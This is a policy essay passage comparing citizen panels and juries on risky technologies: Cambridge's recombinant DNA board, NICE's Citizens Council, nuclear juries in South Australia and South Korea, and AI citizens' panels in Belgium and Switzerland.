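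The National Library of Medicine, which has published a copy of the regulations, gives two examples of how the regulations went beyond the federal guidelines. The committees overseeing the research had to include representatives of the laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and workers had to have specific safety training. Technicians handle the material and would be among the first exposed in an accident, so they have a strong reason to report careless practice.

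The city council passed an ordinance in February 1977, over Vellucci's opposition. Time called its standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's, which is fair for the laboratory rules but overlooks that the ordinance applied to more researchers. The federal guidelines then covered only the NIH's own scientists and university researchers with federal funding. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city to conform strictly to those guidelines, so private companies they had not covered had to follow the same rules as Harvard. The city also created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to monitor compliance.

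Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports that this made Cambridge the first community in the United States to regulate the research. The version of the rule that the city adopted in 1993, which appears in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), still requires strict conformity with the NIH guidelines, including any later amendments or replacements. The city therefore doesn't have to rewrite its law whenever the science advances. But a federal agency can change the level of risk that residents bear without consulting them, unless the city's health commissioner uses the power to issue further regulations.

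Local control did not drive the industry away. Sam Lipson, the city official who ran the committee's staff, told Cambridge Day that 130 biotechnology companies held permits for biological research in Cambridge, and that the established system of oversight had been part of the city's appeal. Lipson has an interest in crediting the oversight, and companies also had obvious reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT, but his account at least suggests that the conditions were not prohibitive. Cambridge Day also reported that there have been no known public health crises linked to the research anywhere. That record fits the board's decision to allow the work, but it can't show that Cambridge's extra conditions prevented any harm, because places without them had no known crisis either.

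### The NICE Citizens Council

NICE has to make moral judgements as well as scientific ones, because the NHS has a limited budget and money spent on one group of patients is not available for another. *NICE and Fair?*, a study of NICE's policies from 1999 to 2018, recounts that NICE set up its Citizens Council in 2002 after acknowledging that it and its committees had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the social values of the people the NHS served.

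The Council had 30 members. In slides for a 2006 conference on the internet, published as IW3C2's *Health and the Web*, NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, called them a stratified random sample, meaning that the organisers divided the population by age, gender, socio-economic status, ethnicity, disability and region, and selected people from each group. Rawlins nevertheless described them as a cross-section that was "not representative". He wanted to involve 300 or even 3,000 people while keeping the discussion, and wondered if the web could help.

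The Council met in the style of a citizens' jury, often for three days, to answer a question set by NICE. According to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016), topics usually came from NICE's advisory bodies, when their work on guidance raised an issue that required a value judgement. The Council thus had less control over its agenda than a Danish panel, which wrote its own questions. It also did not always write its own reports. Geoff Watts wrote the one on health inequalities on the members' behalf, after a meeting run by professional facilitators.

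The Council's topics have included compulsory public health measures, patient safety, smoking, innovation and incentives to improve health, according to Participedia. In 2003 NICE asked the Council whether a patient's age should affect decisions about treatment. Every member thought it should in some circumstances (NICE Citizens Council, 2003).

Members often disagreed, and the Council reported its votes. In June 2006 they considered whether public health policy should try to improve everyone's health or also give particular help to the most disadvantaged. Watts's *Report on NICE Citizens Council meeting inequalities in health* records that 15 members leaned towards helping the disadvantaged, ten preferred the other option and one was undecided. A split in such a small group is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, which is a good reason to want a larger group, as Rawlins did. Even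 if the 25 who chose an option had been a simple random sample judging independently, their 60% majority would have been compatible with public support between about 41% and 77%.

### How the reports entered NICE's guidance

After each meeting, NICE published the Council's report for comment, and its board of directors then discussed the report and a summary of the comments. In 2005 the board drew on the Council's work to issue *Social value judgements*, which set out 13 principles for NICE's committees. The committees used these principles when they assessed particular treatments. A Council report could therefore influence many decisions, but only if the board first turned it into a principle.

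*NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* lists government policies, research, workshops, public consultations and the experience of board and committee members as sources of advice for the board, alongside the Council's recommendations. NICE's decisions ultimately reflected the values that the board endorsed.

This makes it hard to trace the Council's influence. If one of the board's principles matches a Council report, the board may have taken the principle from the report, or it may have already held that view and found the Council's agreement useful. A case where the Council and the board disagreed is more informative.

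### The rule of rescue

The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the impulse to save an identifiable person from imminent death, even when the money could do more good elsewhere. For example, people will spend a great deal searching for a lost climber when the same sum spent on safer roads might save several people whom nobody can identify in advance.

The rule conflicts with NICE's usual way of assessing value for money. NICE measures the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. NICE then calculates the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

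(cost of the new treatment − cost of the best alternative) ÷ (QALYs from the new treatment − QALYs from the best alternative)

Suppose a new cancer drug costs £30,000 more than the existing treatment and gives a patient an extra six months at 80% of full health. The gain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 QALYs, so each QALY costs £75,000. If the NHS could buy QALYs elsewhere for £20,000 each, the same £30,000 would buy 1.5 QALYs. Paying for the drug would give one visible patient 0.4 QALYs, but other patients would lose 1.5, almost four times as much.

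In January 2006 NICE asked the Council whether there was a preference for saving people in imminent danger of dying over improving other people's lives or preventing many future deaths, for example by treating high blood pressure. If the Council thought NICE should ignore this preference, it had to explain why; otherwise, it had to say when NICE should apply it and within what limits.

Members found the term unhelpful because it could mean anything from immediate life-saving to making terminally ill people more comfortable. They replaced it with "exceptional case", as NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006) records. Of the 27 members, 21 said NICE should apply the rule in certain exceptional cases. The other six opposed any exceptions, arguing that the NHS had no duty to save life at any cost and had duties to groups as well as individuals. This majority is firmer than the vote on inequalities. With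 the same assumptions about sampling, it would be compatible with public support of roughly 59% to 89%.

The majority listed 11 factors for NICE to consider. Some concerned the patient, such as whether treatment would avert immediate death, whether it offered a good chance of longer life, and whether its side effects would outweigh the benefit. Others concerned everyone else, such as whether the cost would be prohibitive for the NHS, whether an exception would encourage other patient groups to lobby for poor-value treatments, and whether people would think less of their society if it appeared to act inhumanely.

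The Council did not say how much weight each factor should have. A committee could have considered all 11 and still not known whether to pay £75,000 per QALY for the cancer drug in the example.

### Why NICE overruled the Council

Two years later NICE rejected the rule. The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much* reported that the decision overruled the Council and came while the drug industry was pressing NICE to disregard costs for life-saving treatments. NICE reasoned that spending too much on one patient might deny care to others. Cookson and colleagues, in *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue* (2008), also doubted that national policy should apply the rule.

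NICE's *Our principles* still states that NICE "cannot apply" the rule. NICE has a legal duty to consider the balance between costs and benefits. It also explains that its recommendations have to take account of everyone who uses health services now or will use them in the future, including those who are "not known and not represented". This is a serious argument, because patients who lose care when the NHS buys an expensive drug can't come to a meeting and describe their illness.

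However, NICE defined the rule as a desire to help an identifiable person in danger "no matter how much it costs". The Council's majority had not asked for this. Two of its 11 factors dealt directly with cost and cost-effectiveness, and none required the patient to be identifiable. NICE therefore had good reason to reject an unlimited rule, but that reason did not apply to the Council's more modest proposal to spend more in exceptional cases.

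After the 2008 edition of *Social value judgements*, NICE made exceptions of its own. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) describes a usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, with higher limits for some treatments. For patients expected to live less than 24 months, NICE in effect accepted up to £50,000 per QALY if a treatment extended life by at least three months. For some drugs for very rare diseases, the limit was £100,000, or up to £300,000 if the benefit was especially large.

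The exception for people near the end of life resembles what the Council's majority wanted, but that does not prove the Council caused it, since drug companies and patient groups had also demanded more generous treatment. In November 2008 NICE returned to the subject and asked the Council when it should recommend treatments that cost more than the usual limit. Members again disagreed about which factors should count and how much. The Council's *Departing from the threshold* expresses the hope that members' votes might guide the committees who "do for real what we have done only in our imaginations".

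### What replaced the Council

The Council's last report, on the use of anonymised care records, appeared in November 2015. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence that the Council had met since. According to iDSI, NICE had intended to use a 2014 Council report on fairness and efficiency to update *Social value judgements*. NICE instead replaced the document in January 2020.

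Charlton compared the old and new texts. The 2005 edition had 7,041 words and the replacement had 3,108. The share devoted to procedure rose from about 15% in 2008 to 45%, while the share on the moral content of decisions fell from 50% to 32%. Charlton objects that the new text doesn't properly explain why NICE makes exceptions for some groups of patients. NICE had based its claim to fairness partly on accountability for reasonableness, a theory that requires a public body to publish the reasons for its decisions. Charlton argues that NICE was not transparent enough by that standard.

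Since 2021 NICE has consulted the public through its NICE Listens programme. According to one of its contract notices, the programme performs "a similar function" to the Council but can adapt to different topics and timescales. The Council was a standing body, whereas NICE now invites a new sample of people for each topic and pays an outside contractor to run the discussions. Participants learn about the subject, question experts and work with the contractor on recommendations, which go to NICE's executives and board.

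| Topic | Year | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Health inequalities | 2021 | 28 |
| Environmental sustainability | 2022 | 23 |
| Which topics NICE should prioritise | 2023 | 56 |
| Extra weight for severe disease | 2025 | 23 |

Recruiting a new sample for each topic involves more people over time and reduces the danger that members come to think like the institution they advise. But the participants have no experience from earlier topics, and can't easily return to complain if NICE ignores them.

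The 2025 dialogue returned to a question close to the rule of rescue. NICE now uses a formula that gives more weight to health gains for people with severe conditions, and it wanted to know what the public thought. The 23 participants met in four workshops, and NICE is using their views to design a survey of a large, representative sample. This goes some way towards what Rawlins wanted in 2006. The small group can explore why people hold their views, and the survey can measure how common those views are, although most respondents won't have had the same chance to learn and deliberate.

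### Why Cambridge's conditions became binding

Neither body is a clean test of selection by lottery. Sullivan chose the Cambridge members himself. NICE used some form of random selection, but its chairman said the resulting group was not representative.

The two bodies also had similar formal powers, but their advice had very different effects. The Cambridge board's duty was only to advise the commissioner of health, who was also its chair. Its conditions became binding because elected councillors voted for them. NICE's board could similarly have adopted the Council's view on exceptional cases, but chose not to.

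Cambridge's councillors had stopped a particular set of experiments for a few months and needed to decide what to do when the moratorium ended. The board gave them an answer they could write into an ordinance. NICE asked the Council a general question that applied to every expensive treatment, and received a list of considerations that still needed weighing. NICE could also keep assessing drugs without settling the question.

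The content of the advice mattered too. The Cambridge board largely endorsed rules that a federal agency had already written, and it let the universities resume their work in return for fairly cheap precautions. The majority of NICE's Council wanted NICE to depart from its normal method, to the detriment of other patients. Cambridge shows that a city will turn a lay board's conditions into law when they are close to what the experts' own regulator recommends. Refusing to let the work resume would have tested the board's authority much harder, since the city council had split 5–4 over a pause of only three months.

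## Citizens' verdicts on nuclear projects in South Australia and South Korea

The Cambridge board allowed the research it examined to continue, but in 2016 a far larger citizens' jury in South Australia rejected a nuclear waste store that the state government was considering. A year later a panel in South Korea voted to finish two reactors that the president had promised to stop. Both projects carried a small chance of a severe accident, and both verdicts disappointed the governments that had asked for them. Unlike the South Australian premier, the South Korean president had promised beforehand to follow the result.

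### South Australia: the proposed waste store

In March 2015 the South Australian government set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, on whether the state should expand its part in the nuclear industry. Led by Kevin Scarce, a former governor of the state, the commission published 12 recommendations in May 2016. One was to pursue a facility for high-level nuclear waste, mainly spent reactor fuel, which other countries would pay the state to take.

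In *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, Jim Green, who edits an anti-nuclear bulletin, gives the quantities as 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste. The commission estimated that the business could earn $100 billion more than it cost, according to *“There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this”* on the Adelaide news site InDaily.

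Jay Weatherill, South Australia's Labor premier, advocated public deliberation. The newDemocracy Foundation, a research organisation that runs citizens' juries, designed the process for him. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) is a review of the process by the foundation's research director. The government's brief was to make the community's input "visible and central to the final decision". The foundation's project page, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement*, described the outcome as a "gateway decision" on whether there was broad social consent to keep pursuing the idea. Neither phrase committed Weatherill to following the jury's recommendation.

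### Two juries chosen by lottery

The first jury, which had 52 members, met in July 2016 to read the royal commission's report and identify what the whole state should discuss. It judged the waste store the most important part. A government agency then took the jury's themes of safety, trust, community consent and economics to 120 places around the state, including 31 Aboriginal communities.

The second jury had to say whether the state should take the waste. It had 328 members, including some from the first jury, and was larger than any citizens' assembly in the OECD's data. The organisers made it this large partly because journalists often ask how 20 to 50 people can represent a population. They drew both juries at random to match a demographic profile.

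Carson estimates that about 5% of the jurors arrived with strongly held views, roughly the same share as in the wider community. She also thinks a subject this contentious may inevitably attract activists. Only about four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, although Aboriginal communities had some of the strongest objections to the plan. A lottery that matches the population gives a small minority few seats, however much the decision affects that minority.

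### How the jurors chose their witnesses

The second jury met for six days over three weekends. Each juror had five red stickers to vote for the witnesses they wanted to hear, as one juror explained in InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016). This gave them more control than a Danish panel had, but the resulting witness list was lopsided. All four economic experts they chose opposed the plan, according to one of them, Richard Blandy, who defended the jury in InDaily's *Clear-headed citizens’ jury refused to be dazzled* (2016).

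Voting with stickers can exclude one side even when the jury is fairly evenly divided. Suppose 197 of 328 jurors (60%) lean against a project and all put their stickers on the same five critics, while the other 131 put theirs on five supporters. Each critic gets more votes than any supporter, so the critics take all five places. Reserving places for each side would prevent this.

DemocracyCo, the company that ran the meetings, added three witnesses to the list after the vote. Its chief executive, Emma Lawson, said jurors had asked about the economic modelling and the health effects of radiation but had not chosen anyone to explain them. Some jurors suspected the company of trying to help the nuclear side. Brett Aylen, an architect on the jury, felt "a little bit manipulated" and said he would have minded less if the organisers had said beforehand that they might add witnesses.

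Interest groups disagreed about the selection too. Nigel McBride of Business SA, a business lobby, thought opponents were overrepresented and praised DemocracyCo. Craig Wilkins of the Conservation Council said the government had badly underestimated the time and resources such a large jury would need.

### Too little time and a hostile room

Carson considers the fourth day the most successful. Jurors spent an hour in groups of seven discussing what they had learned, then moved to new tables and did it again. They wrote down the best arguments for and against the plan, sorted these into themes and drafted one page on each theme. By evening they had a good draft. But on the fifth day, sessions ran late and left less time for writing.

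The agency had six months for its statewide consultation, but Carson thinks a project of this size needed two years. Meeting on both days of a weekend also lowered the response to invitations and left jurors less time to think between sessions.

Towards the end, some jurors put red dots on their name tags to signal that they would vote no. The organisers recorded about 30 comments from others who felt intimidated. Carson likens this to wearing a "guilty" badge on a criminal jury. She argues that smaller groups would have helped and that, with hindsight, the foundation should have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people before bringing them together.

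An official advisory board that oversaw the consultation had similar concerns. InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016) reported that the board called the scale of the second jury "problematic", noted public criticism of the choice of economic witnesses, and mentioned claims that some jurors had pressured others while the minority report was being written. The board had not chosen the jury format, so it had some reason to distance itself from the outcome. But the foundation's executive director said he didn't strongly disagree, which makes the concerns more credible.

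### The vote against the waste store

On 6 November 2016 the jury delivered its report to Weatherill. About two thirds of its members opposed taking the waste under any circumstances. A minority report recorded the other view.

Weatherill summarised their reasons to parliament nine days later, in a statement published as Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016). He called trust the central theme. The jurors did not trust the commission's economic modelling or the government's ability to build and run the store. They also gave great weight to the views of Aboriginal South Australians, whose past experience of the nuclear industry had left them deeply distrustful. Weatherill said Aboriginal people had expected others to override them by force of numbers, but the non-Aboriginal jurors had taken up their views.

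The government had also surveyed a representative sample of 4,000 South Australians, of whom 43% supported pursuing a store and 37% opposed it. Chance in selecting jurors can't plausibly explain the difference between the survey and the jury. Even if everyone who did not express support had opposed the store, opposition would have been 57%, and a simple random sample of 328 people would then have been very unlikely to contain 67% opponents.

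Other explanations are possible. The evidence may have changed people's minds, or opponents may have been more willing to give up three weekends. The selection of witnesses and social pressure may also have swayed some jurors. The survey asked about pursuing the idea, which is a smaller commitment than agreeing to take the waste. Without a record of how each juror would have voted on the first morning, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

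### How the plan ended

Weatherill told parliament that the government would not change its policy or the law for the time being. He contrasted the jury's opposition with the survey and the views of more than 50,000 people who took part in the consultation, and concluded that only a referendum could establish public consent. He also said that if the project went ahead, the local Aboriginal community would have a final veto.

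Within days of the verdict, Steven Marshall, the leader of the opposition Liberal Party, had withdrawn his support for the plan. McBride, who had favoured it, told InDaily in *DUMPED* (2016) that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead". In June 2017 Weatherill also declared the plan dead, saying it could not work without support from both main parties. He said he did not regret the jury.

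In a speech recorded in the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Waste Storage Facility (Prohibition) (Public Money) Amendment Bill* (2017), Greens member Mark Parnell complained that the government had left people uncertain for six months and wasted over $13 million on the exercise. He wanted to repeal a 2016 amendment that let the government spend public money on consulting people about a waste store, because he feared that a later government could use it to reopen the subject. Law Society Journal's *Reclaiming the normative power of law* (2025) describes Weatherill's response to the jury as strategic.

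The jury seems to have mattered mainly by changing which positions the parties could safely take. Its verdict made it easier for Marshall to oppose the plan, and his opposition gave Weatherill a reason to drop it that did not depend on the jury. Marshall may have wanted to break with the government anyway, since an election was due in March 2018.

### South Korea: whether to finish two reactors

President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 after promising to move South Korea away from nuclear power and to stop Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two 1,400-megawatt reactors under construction near Busan. The nuclear regulator had already approved them. Work was 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International.

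Moon's government appointed a committee to organise a public deliberation rather than cancel the project outright, and the company building the reactors suspended work for three months. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported that the company expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million). Moon promised to respect whatever the committee recommended, according to Aju Daily.

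### A survey before and after deliberation

The committee used a form of deliberative poll. It ran four rounds of surveys, which included telephone interviews with 20,006 people, as VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reported. A randomly selected panel then studied the question and heard presentations from experts and a range of interest groups, and 471 people took part in the final survey. Unlike the jurors in Adelaide, who had run short of writing time, the panel members did not have to draft a joint text.

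On 20 October 2017 the committee's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, announced that 59.5% of the panel wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, quotes him saying that members had become "increasingly convinced" as the deliberation went on. Many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views.

The majority was larger than many observers had expected. The committee gave a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points, which would put support for finishing the reactors between about 56% and 63%. That margin covers only random sampling error, not bias from people choosing whether to take part.

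### What the Korean panel wanted

The committee said that a stable power supply was one of the main reasons members gave for finishing the reactors. Members also answered a separate question about the future of nuclear power in South Korea. Power Magazine gives the results:

| Preferred share of nuclear power | Panel members |
|---|---|
| Reduce it | 53.2% |
| Keep it as it was | 35.5% |
| Increase it | 9.7% |

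Since 59.5% of the panel wanted to finish the reactors and 53.2% wanted less nuclear power, at least 12.7%, or about 60 people, must have wanted both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think the country should build no more reactors and still prefer to finish two that are almost a third built. A single vote on Shin-Kori would have hidden that position, and politicians could have read the result as general approval of nuclear power.

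### Moon kept his promise

Two days after the announcement, Moon said construction would quickly resume. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he asked people who had supported his pledge to stop the reactors to accept the recommendation as well. He also promised to make nuclear reactors safer.

The outcome tested the promise because Moon had wanted to abandon the reactors. If the panel had agreed with him, nobody could have told whether he was following its advice or his own policy.

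His promise covered only one decision, not the country's long-term policy. In January 2026 the energy ministry released polling in which 90% of South Koreans called nuclear power necessary. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* put support for building new reactors as planned at 70%, while the same outlet's *Over 60% of Public Support Proceeding with New Nuclear Power Plants* used the lower figure in its headline. The government was expected to proceed with two new large plants, so the panel's vote for a smaller nuclear share clearly did not bind later governments. The poll respondents had not deliberated, so their answers are not directly comparable with that vote.

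### Why only one government bound itself

Moon had to decide soon whether to finish the reactors or abandon them, because every month of delay cost money. Both choices were politically awkward. Cancelling would have meant writing off $1.4 billion, and continuing on his own authority would have broken a campaign promise. Agreeing in advance to follow the committee allowed him to continue without appearing simply to have changed his mind. This may not have been his motive, but it made the commitment politically easier for him.

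The panel's choice was also easy to carry out, because the government could begin either course of action within days. NICE's Citizens Council, by contrast, agreed on 11 factors that officials would later need to interpret. A very close vote would have been harder to handle, because the margin of error would have exceeded the gap between the two sides and the committee might have had to use its own judgement.

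Weatherill faced no similar deadline, because South Australia had no waste store and would still have none if he did nothing. A yes from the jury would only have started a project that would last decades and need the support of later governments, so he could not credibly have promised to carry it out.

He could have promised to accept a no, since that would have required him only to drop the plan. Its economic appeal probably made him reluctant. Carson writes that the government was under pressure over jobs and the economy, and such a promise would have let a few hundred people rule out a possible $100 billion. Leaving the mandate vague kept the option open, but it also gave jurors less reason to believe their work would count.

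### Judging the danger or the people in charge

Neither panel set a risk tolerance in the sense of a maximum acceptable likelihood of harm. The South Korean members voted on two reactors that the regulator had already approved, and their best-known reason for going ahead was a reliable electricity supply. The South Australian jurors discussed safety, but the reasons Weatherill singled out concerned the commission, the government and the treatment of Aboriginal people.

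Distrust of the people in charge can be a judgement about risk, because the chance of an accident depends partly on how well somebody runs the site. Suppose engineers put the annual chance of a serious leak at 1 in 1 million if the operator is competent and 1 in 10,000 if it is careless. A juror who thinks there is a 10% chance of a careless operator should estimate the risk as:

(0.9 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.1 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1 in 92,000

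This is about 11 times the engineers' figure for a competent operator. A juror who thinks carelessness is as likely as competence would get about 1 in 20,000. The two jurors could accept every engineering estimate and still reach figures that differ almost fivefold.

HSE's definition of tolerating a risk likewise depends on confidence in whoever controls it. Citizens are also better able to judge whether a government has kept its promises than to check a calculation about underground corrosion. On this view, the South Australian jurors used the evidence they were most competent to assess.

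This defence has difficulties. The waste would stay dangerous for far longer than any government lasts, so a low opinion of Weatherill's ministers is weak evidence about whoever would run the store a century later. The consultation itself can also cause distrust. Carson writes that the agency's publicity appeared to be selling the plan, and that jurors showed it to facilitators as proof that the government had already decided. On the first day, speakers explained how the royal commission had worked instead of describing what the state would build. A better-run consultation might have reduced distrust without making the waste any safer.

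Two of the jury's objections were not about the likelihood of an accident. Jurors who did not believe the economic forecasts had no reliable benefit to weigh against the danger, so even a very small risk might not have been worth taking. The objection about Aboriginal consent concerned who had the right to agree to the store. A lower estimate of the chance of a leak would not have answered it, but the veto that Weatherill later offered to a local Aboriginal community at least addressed it.

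The Cambridge board had also heard from experts who disagreed, and it set conditions for the research to proceed. Most of the South Australian jurors ruled out the store under any circumstances, so the government learned that they distrusted it but not what would have earned their trust. Separate votes on the hazard, the economic case, the operator and Aboriginal consent would have shown which objections a different plan could address.

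## Panels on AI convened by governments and universities

The nuclear panels in South Australia and South Korea each considered a project that a government could approve or cancel. Governments and universities have asked panels on AI much broader questions, usually about how society should develop and use the technology. Organisers in Belgium, Taiwan and French-speaking Switzerland have published detailed accounts of such panels. All three were advisory, and none of the convenors promised to adopt the results.

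### Belgium: 60 people and three broad questions

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a citizens' panel on AI during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. The panel met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. The panel's report, which the Belgian presidency published in 2024 as *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, describes the process.

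The organisers posted 16,200 invitations, and 1,170 people (7.2%) volunteered, though the Belgian foreign ministry's website lists 1,070 volunteers. Because disadvantaged people volunteer less often, the organisers sent them half of the letters. They also wanted a third of the panel to be between 16 and 25. Members received €320, and the organisers arranged childcare and paid for hotel rooms for people who lived far away. All 60 members came to the first weekend, and three dropped out later.

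The extra letters did not fully correct the imbalance in education. The organisers wanted 22% of members to have no more than lower secondary schooling, but only ten of the 60 (17%) did. People with higher education took 47% of the seats instead of the intended 41%. The organisers set no quota for attitudes to AI.

The ministry asked the panel how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it saw, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers suggested that members describe a "vision" instead of recommending specific measures, because they feared technical advice would soon be out of date. This also made it harder to check whether the panel's ideas were adopted, since almost any policy can fit a broad vision.

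### How the Belgian panel learned about AI

The first weekend began with demonstrations of 15 applications in fields such as health care, defence and job placement. The organisers left out an opening lecture on AI because they did not want to impose a framework on the discussion. They also left out explanations of how the technology works because they saw the members' expertise as social and human. Experts from universities, business and government then responded to the points the members had raised.

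A Danish panel also started from its own concerns, but its members read background material first and had some choice of experts. In Brussels the organisers chose the speakers and provided no initial briefing. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026), an observational study in *Politics and Governance*, found that early discussions therefore lacked a common understanding of what AI was. Members did receive a list of books, films and television series, including a book by Microsoft's president, another by the head of Microsoft AI, and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*.

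Leaving out how the technology works may do little harm when the subject is deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, because people can judge the damage from a fake video without knowing how a model produced it. Without learning something about how engineers train and test models, they would find it much harder to judge whether a developer could lose control of one.

### The nine messages

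The panel approved nine key messages almost unanimously. They covered work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's position in the world, global agreements and human control.

The members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and they suggested a tax on robots as one way to pay for retraining. They objected to the power of a few mostly non-European companies and preferred several competing European firms to a single large one. They also proposed that the EU assess every use of AI against environmental and social criteria and penalise suppliers whose products did not meet them. They admitted that their position on the economy was not fully developed and asked for a separate panel on it.

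### More trust after three weekends

Members completed the same questionnaire before and after the panel. They gave scores from 1 (completely disagree, or no trust) to 5 (completely agree, or complete trust).

| Statement or question | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
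| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The panel's report describes the increase in trust in AI as "a rise of 26%", which does not match its own figures. The average score rose from 2.6 to 3.8, which is 46% of the starting score, or 30% of the range of possible scores.

The fall in concern about employment is surprising because the panel's first message warned of job losses and lower pay. Perhaps members came to expect that most people would find other work, but still wanted governments to manage the change.

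The choice of speakers could explain part of the increase in trust. Petit and Oleart attended all three weekends and report that speakers mostly presented AI's potential in a positive light, with exceptions such as deepfakes. The organisers thought members were too critical in the early sessions, so they changed which experts would speak on the final weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. A convenor that did this on a panel about risk tolerance could raise the level of risk members would accept, even if every speaker told the truth.

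### Too late for the AI Act

The foreign ministry said it wanted to know whether the EU's AI Act had adequately addressed citizens' concerns. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, with stricter rules for higher levels and a ban on uses at the highest. EU negotiators had agreed on the text on 9 December 2023, a month before the ministry sent out the invitations, so the panel had almost no chance of changing it.

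Members disagreed most clearly with the Act on deepfakes. They were surprised that it treated deepfakes as low risk, and asked the EU to move them to the high-risk category because of the damage they could do to individuals and democracy.

The panel presented its messages to politicians on 25 May 2024. Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, replied that the Act already covered some of the points but others, such as education, were new. The Belgian prime minister said the results could feed into EU policy, and Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, said they could "inspire all levels of governance". Neither made a specific promise in the remarks quoted in Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*.

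The ministry also hoped to influence the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which the EU adopted on 27 June. The timing was better in this case, but the messages were so general that a similar phrase in the agenda would be weak evidence of influence.

### The virtual worlds panel and "citizenwashing"

Petit and Oleart compared the Belgian panel with one that the European Commission held from February to April 2023. In the Commission's panel, 150 people from across the EU discussed virtual worlds, which are computer-generated environments where people can meet and work. Missions Publiques, a French consultancy that specializes in public participation, helped run both panels.

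Petit and Oleart accuse the convenors of "citizenwashing", which means creating the impression that citizens are shaping a policy without seriously considering their views. They argue that both panels built support for existing EU policies, which large technology companies had influenced through lobbying.

They give detailed evidence on the virtual worlds panel. The Commission took for granted that companies should develop "desirable and fair virtual worlds" and asked what should guide that development. Experts answered members' questions only at the end of the first weekend, while an improv theatre group gave comic answers to the same questions. At the second session, a manager from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organisers showed the company's promotional video without inviting a critic to respond. During the last weekend, one member still had to ask what the metaverse was.

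The panel made 23 recommendations, only one of which mentioned binding legislation. In July 2023 the Commission published its own plan for virtual worlds, citing the recommendations on specific points or to support its arguments.

In Belgium, Petit and Oleart counted more than 40 experts, largely from research, consulting and business. They noted that trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. They also report that one member pointed out that speakers on defence often discussed the war in Ukraine but not Israel's military use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted the member and moved on to someone else, although the expert later addressed the point briefly.

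These observations are good evidence that the organisers restricted the discussion, but weaker evidence that they determined its conclusions. Petit and Oleart write that the Belgian panel's economic ideas mostly concerned private investment and low taxes, and that it paid little attention to environmental effects. But in its report, the panel calls technology monopolies a danger to democracy, suggests a robot tax and a universal basic income, and devotes one of its nine messages to the environment. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups, and they acknowledge that their interpretation is partly subjective.

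A panel may also agree with a government without being steered, simply because the citizens share the government's view. A convenor could test this by giving two panels the same question and letting critics of the government's policy choose the experts for one of them.

In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, Davies (2024) found that many of the panel's nine messages resembled those of the People's Panel on AI, which the British group Connected by Data had held in November 2023. He had attended the presentation of the Belgian results on behalf of Connected by Data, which was studying options for a global citizens' assembly. The resemblance makes it less likely that the Belgian organisers produced the conclusions by themselves, although both panels may have heard similar arguments.

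### Switzerland: what the lottery corrected

In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva over two weekends. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures on dropouts at each stage of recruitment.

The organisers sent a questionnaire about AI to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, supplied by the Swiss statistical office, and 734 people (10.5%) answered. Of those, 177 (2.5% of the people contacted) were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers then drew 40 members at random, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to meet targets for age, sex, education and political position.

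| Trait | Survey respondents (734) | Available volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Left (0–3 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The political percentages exclude people who did not state a position.

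Graduates were more likely than other respondents to volunteer, but the weighted draw overcorrected for this and left them underrepresented in the assembly. People from Vaud, where EPFL is located, were also overrepresented among the volunteers, and the draw removed about half of that excess. People on the political right were underrepresented among the volunteers and remained slightly underrepresented in the assembly. Three of the 37 members who stated a position were on the right, one fewer than if the assembly had matched the survey.

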